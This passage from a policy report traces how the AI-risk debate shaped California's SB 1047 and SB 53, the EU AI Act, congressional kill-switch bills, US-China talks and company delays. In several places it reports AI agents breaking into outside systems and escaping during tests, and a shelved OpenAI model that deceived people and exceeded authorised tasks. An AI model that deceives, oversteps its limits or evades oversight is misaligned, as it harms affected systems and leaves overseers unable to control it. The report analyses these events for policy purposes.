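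**Audits and transparency.** Developers should have to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they think a system is safe. Independent auditors should examine models during training and at the end of it. Employees who report problems and outside researchers who test models need legal protection.

Rapid self-improvement by AI would be dangerous if it happened in secret, so governments should watch for it and companies should quickly publish what they learn about new abilities and safety incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan have their own reason to want this information, because they accept that self-improvement could prove their view wrong.

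They also want governments to employ more people who understand AI. *Radical Optionality* argues that building this expertise takes years, so a government that waits until AI has transformed society will start too late.

The agreement has two large gaps. First, the six did not say what a government should do if an audit found a dangerous system and the company wanted to continue. *AI 2027* predicts that methods of control will fail as systems become more capable than people, which would be a strong reason to stop, while Kapoor and Narayanan have more faith in control. Second, *Gradual Disempowerment* had no representative among the six. They agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose their influence through that spread.

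### When precaution pays

Simple arithmetic helps to explain why people who disagree so much about the danger can agree on audits but not on bans. A precaution is worth its cost if

chance of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss > cost of the precaution

The table uses invented numbers for a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The sceptic puts the chance of this catastrophe at 1% and the worried reader puts it at 20%.

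| Precaution | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Share of risk removed | Expected loss avoided | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits, sceptic | $2 billion | 1% | 20% | $20 billion | Yes |
| Audits, worried reader | $2 billion | 20% | 20% | $400 billion | Yes |
| Long ban, sceptic | $500 billion | 1% | 50% | $50 billion | No |
| Long ban, worried reader | $500 billion | 20% | 50% | $1,000 billion | Yes |
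| Long ban that others evade, worried reader | $500 billion | 20% | 4% | $80 billion | No |

With these numbers, audits are worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 0.1%. The ban is worthwhile only above 10%, so the two readers will disagree about it unless one of them changes their estimate. The last row represents Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to nonproliferation. Even someone very worried should reject an expensive ban that rivals can easily get around.

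A ban can also be dangerous, because a government with the power to decide who may build AI could use that power to entrench itself. If the ban in the fourth row created a 6% chance of an equally damaging abuse, that would add $600 billion to the expected cost, bringing the total to $1,100 billion, more than the ban saves.

The calculation is much less useful when the loss is human extinction. If the loss were a thousand times larger, the ban would be worthwhile at a probability of only 0.01%, and nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely. Bareis and colleagues argue that such futures cannot be proved or disproved, and would rather examine how societies use AI now. Their argument is a fair objection to unlimited restrictions based on a tiny, uncertain probability, but a weaker reason to reject cheap precautions, or temporary ones that a government can drop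 if the danger fades.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Guarding against future AI risks takes attention as well as money. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 demand by the editors of *Nature* to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics who take this view want more work on problems such as police use of AI against vulnerable groups and the power of the largest technology companies. Researchers who worry about power concentration share the second concern, so the two agendas partly overlap.

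Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that because officials and researchers have limited time and money, they should spend most of it on more urgent harms, though work on alignment should continue. The July 2025 commentary supported this by claiming that there was still plenty of time, with "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. That claim is now outdated, since about a year later Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development. The point about limited budgets still holds, but it can no longer rest on the claim that there is plenty of time.

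In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether alarming news about AI makes the public care less about its present problems. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

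The threatening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines changed people's ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
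| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How serious they would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, these numbers should be consistently negative. Only one is negative, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses. It also did not recur in the third and largest experiment. The +0.18 is the only change in the table that clearly survived the correction. Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

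Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for campaigning or policy organisations, reached a compatible conclusion. They argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of catastrophe does not distract most people from these subjects.

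*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments that the distraction claim is untrue. That goes too far, because reading five headlines once is very different from years of news coverage, and the participants were not deciding how to spend a budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more carefully that the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which were the subject of the Brookings commentary.

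If a regulator with ten AI specialists assigns four to prepare for an AI takeover, only six are left to investigate faulty benefits software. But some work serves both purposes. A specialist who learns to read AI agents' records could use that skill to find a break-in or a batch of wrongly refused claims. Research on aligning a future superintelligence, however, doesn't help a family refused benefits this year, so it competes with investigations of benefits software for money and staff.

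## How has the disagreement shaped law and company conduct?

Governments and AI companies have made several decisions that match what one side or the other wanted, but that alone does not show that the experts persuaded them. Evidence of influence is good when a decision-maker cites an expert's argument as a reason or when experts help write the rules, but weak when a warning and a decision merely happened around the same time.

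### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow safety plans and to be able to switch off the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Hinton and Bengio backed the bill, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports. LeCun opposed it and called the existential risk behind it an illusion. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate what people do with AI rather than the underlying technology, since the same electric motor can drive a blender or a guided bomb. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University worried that programmers would hesitate to build on a freely available model if its maker might have to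 shut it down.

The companies were also split over the bill: Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic supported it only after State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had weakened it, partly to meet the company's objections.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered the wrong systems. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a huge one, so a law about huge ones could give people false confidence. The bill also took no account of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and in his view it put strict standards on even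 the most basic uses of a large model.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz thought this exaggerated the burden, because the bill mostly required companies to have, publish and follow a safety policy. According to his office, Senator Scott Wiener said the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

It is hard to say how much the sceptical scientists influenced the veto. Newsom's point about critical decisions is close to Ng's argument, but he names no scientist in his message, and some of the state's largest companies also wanted a veto.

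Newsom's later actions are better evidence. When he announced the veto, he said he was working with Li and other researchers on safeguards for AI. Their final report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency and the reporting of incidents. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener then rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to include the report's findings. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Li, a prominent opponent of the first bill, therefore helped to shape the second, though she was one of three people who led the group that wrote the report.

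California's SB 53 treats loss of control over AI as a serious danger but requires fairly little of companies. The legislature listed it alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One way this could happen is that a model evades the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish how they manage such risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. SB 53 doesn't require an off switch or give the state power to stop a release.

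Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes loss of control among these incidents, but only if it leads to injury or major property damage. The break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026 injured nobody and did little known damage, so this part of the law would probably not have required a report. The words "single incident" also exclude gradual disempowerment, such as a ministry slowly losing the ability to run its benefits without AI, even though this could harm far more than 50 people.

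### What the European Union can enforce

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies can show that they are meeting those duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code, and Bengio chaired the group responsible for technical ways to reduce the risks. This gave a worried expert direct influence, but about 1,000 companies, researchers and campaigners commented on the drafts, so nobody can credit a particular clause to him.

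Every company that signs the code's safety chapter must assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code traces loss of control to causes such as misalignment, deception, resistance to having goals changed and power-seeking, which are central to the takeover argument. A company must decide in advance how much risk it will accept and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds this level, a rule that California's law does not include.

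Meta, where LeCun then worked, refused to sign. It cited legal uncertainty and requirements that it said went beyond the Act, so the refusal is not good evidence that LeCun's doubts about takeover led to the decision.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

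The summer's break-ins may become the first big test of these powers. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Some lawyers think the Commission may have no power over such cases, because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, 2026). If they are right, the Act has a gap at the testing stage, where the worst incidents so far began.

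Another part of the Act addresses the more gradual loss of human influence. It classifies software that decides who qualifies for public benefits as high-risk, and requires that people be able to oversee it, understand its limits and override it. Providers must also help those people watch for automation bias. But the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The main official reason was that the technical standards weren't ready.

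### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought his colleagues' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not dismiss it as fake. Researchers who could see the dangers kept working because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the risk of extinction above 10% and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

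Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He did not give Coxon's resignation as a reason. It may have affected the timing, but the dates alone can't establish that.

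Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and to find ways of verifying them.

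He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Musk added his support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. On 13 September he told reporters that whoever won with AI would win, and he called those who wanted a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Vice President JD Vance was also dismissive, saying the companies were "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*).

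LeCun also opposed a slowdown, which fits his view that the summer's break-ins were ordinary security failures. But his agreement with Trump does not mean that he influenced Trump. Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump saw AI mainly as a contest with China. A president could refuse to slow down for that reason even if he thought takeover quite likely.

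Some critics wanted regulation but distrusted the person asking for it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has something to gain if everyone slows down together.

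The response has largely been self-policing by companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei signed but called it only a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

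The worried side had some influence. Two weeks after Trump dismissed the call for a slowdown, his administration was promoting outside evaluators, the first of Amodei's three steps. But the accord contains no limit on speed and no penalty for a company that breaks it, and it mentions possible future laws only vaguely.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress had begun to propose stricter rules before Amodei's essay. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), published by Lieu's office, the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

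The bill came a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. Work on it had probably begun before the disclosure, because a week is very little time to draft a bill and find a sponsor from the other party. The attack may have helped mostly by making people pay attention.

| Measure | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers of the most powerful systems must be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the government could order them to | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
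| Senator John Kennedy's bill | Developers must build in a way to shut their systems down | Kennedy planned to introduce it on 16 September |
| Senate negotiators' draft | AI companies would have a legal duty of care, and the government could block unsafe models. It would override state AI laws | Still a draft in mid-September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pauses advanced AI development and creates a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced in September, not law |

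People worried about AI might disagree over the negotiators' draft of a federal law, which Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would let Washington stop a release, which California cannot do, but it could also cancel California's SB 53. If federal officials then seldom stopped releases, companies might face weaker rules than before.

The most far-reaching measure is the ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that it would cover existing AI systems. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. The link to the experts is fairly direct here, since Sanders arranged a briefing with AI researchers for the week he was promoting the bill, and the bill mainly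 targets the process that many worried researchers consider most dangerous.

In mid-September, senators from both parties told the Associated Press that none of the bills would advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

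### The midterm elections

Supporters may find the next Congress more receptive. Democrats won both houses by wide margins in November. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

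Candidates talked about jobs, chatbots for children, and the electricity bills that many people blame on data centres, so the result was not a vote on whether AI might take over. According to Transformer, AI does not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and those the industry funded did poorly, but this may partly reflect which candidates each group supported, since Democrats won almost everywhere that year.

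These concerns are closer to gradual disempowerment than to takeover. A Congress elected on them may be more willing to protect workers or restrict chatbots than to regulate how companies train their models.

### Talks between the United States and China

The main argument against slowing down is that the United States could lose to China, so an agreement between the two governments would matter more than most national laws. In July the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, warned that AI must not evade human control, as Veiga reported. After a summit in September, the two countries announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

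Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this promise.

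The American and Chinese governments now both use the language of the worried experts, though they might do so for many reasons. Neither has accepted a limit on training or a way for the other to check its data centres. A channel for discussing incidents could still be useful if American AI agents broke into Chinese servers and Chinese officials had to decide within hours whether it was an accident or an attack.

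### What the companies delayed

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks they had authorised (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

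Concern about misalignment clearly changed OpenAI's conduct here, because the company gave the test results as its reason for shelving the release. But Basu recounts a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The decision to shelve the release also came after a summer of bad publicity, when another failure would have been unusually damaging. A sceptic who doesn't expect an AI takeover can still approve of the decision, since customers don't want a deceptive agent either.

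Anthropic's delay came earlier in the process, before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. On 30 November, Amodei revealed that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But he had cited the Hugging Face attack in September as a reason for the industry to slow down, so the attack probably influenced the decision indirectly.

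He called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project instead modeled how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of only two to three days, although the group suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

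Anthropic postponed one training run by six weeks but kept doing research, so the postponement may delay dangerous AI by only a few days, though it may also put Anthropic at some disadvantage against its rivals. Its staff can still test ideas on smaller models, with help from its existing models, and the large run can use what they learn when it starts in January.

The group thinks more highly of Anthropic's decision to wait, as an experiment, 14 days after each new frontier model is ready before using it for research into making AI more capable. Amodei would like the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of what each wait would achieve if companies applied it to every new model during a period of rapid self-improvement.

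| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period has a larger effect than a single delay because it applies to each generation of AI systems. These figures all come from a model in which AI greatly speeds up its own development, so anyone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about that speedup has little reason to trust the figures.

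Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is costly and may matter more than the six weeks.

Even so, Amodei and the AI Futures Project want different policies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think reducing the risks that far would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious,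 and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

They agree on more of the proposed law. Both want mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Both would also let the government block a dangerous model that a company planned to use only internally, a case most existing rules don't cover. Lifland expects officials to face disputed judgment calls over which models to block, because the science of measuring these risks is still poor, but he would rather officials made those decisions than companies.

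### Two lawsuits that pull in opposite directions

The September warnings have also become evidence in court. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Such an agreement can harm customers in the same way as price-fixing, because companies that agree not to improve their products have less need to compete.

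On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

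If an executive says publicly that AI is dangerous and that everyone should slow down, the first group can therefore present the statement as an invitation to collude, and the second group can present it as an admission that the company is knowingly endangering people. This could make executives more cautious about what they say, which would leave the public less informed about risks that insiders can see best.

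A company that slows down alone is safer from the first kind of claim, because that claim depends on an agreement with competitors. This protects a decision like Anthropic's six-week delay but not the second step of Amodei's plan, in which rivals would limit their pace together. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for an exemption. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.
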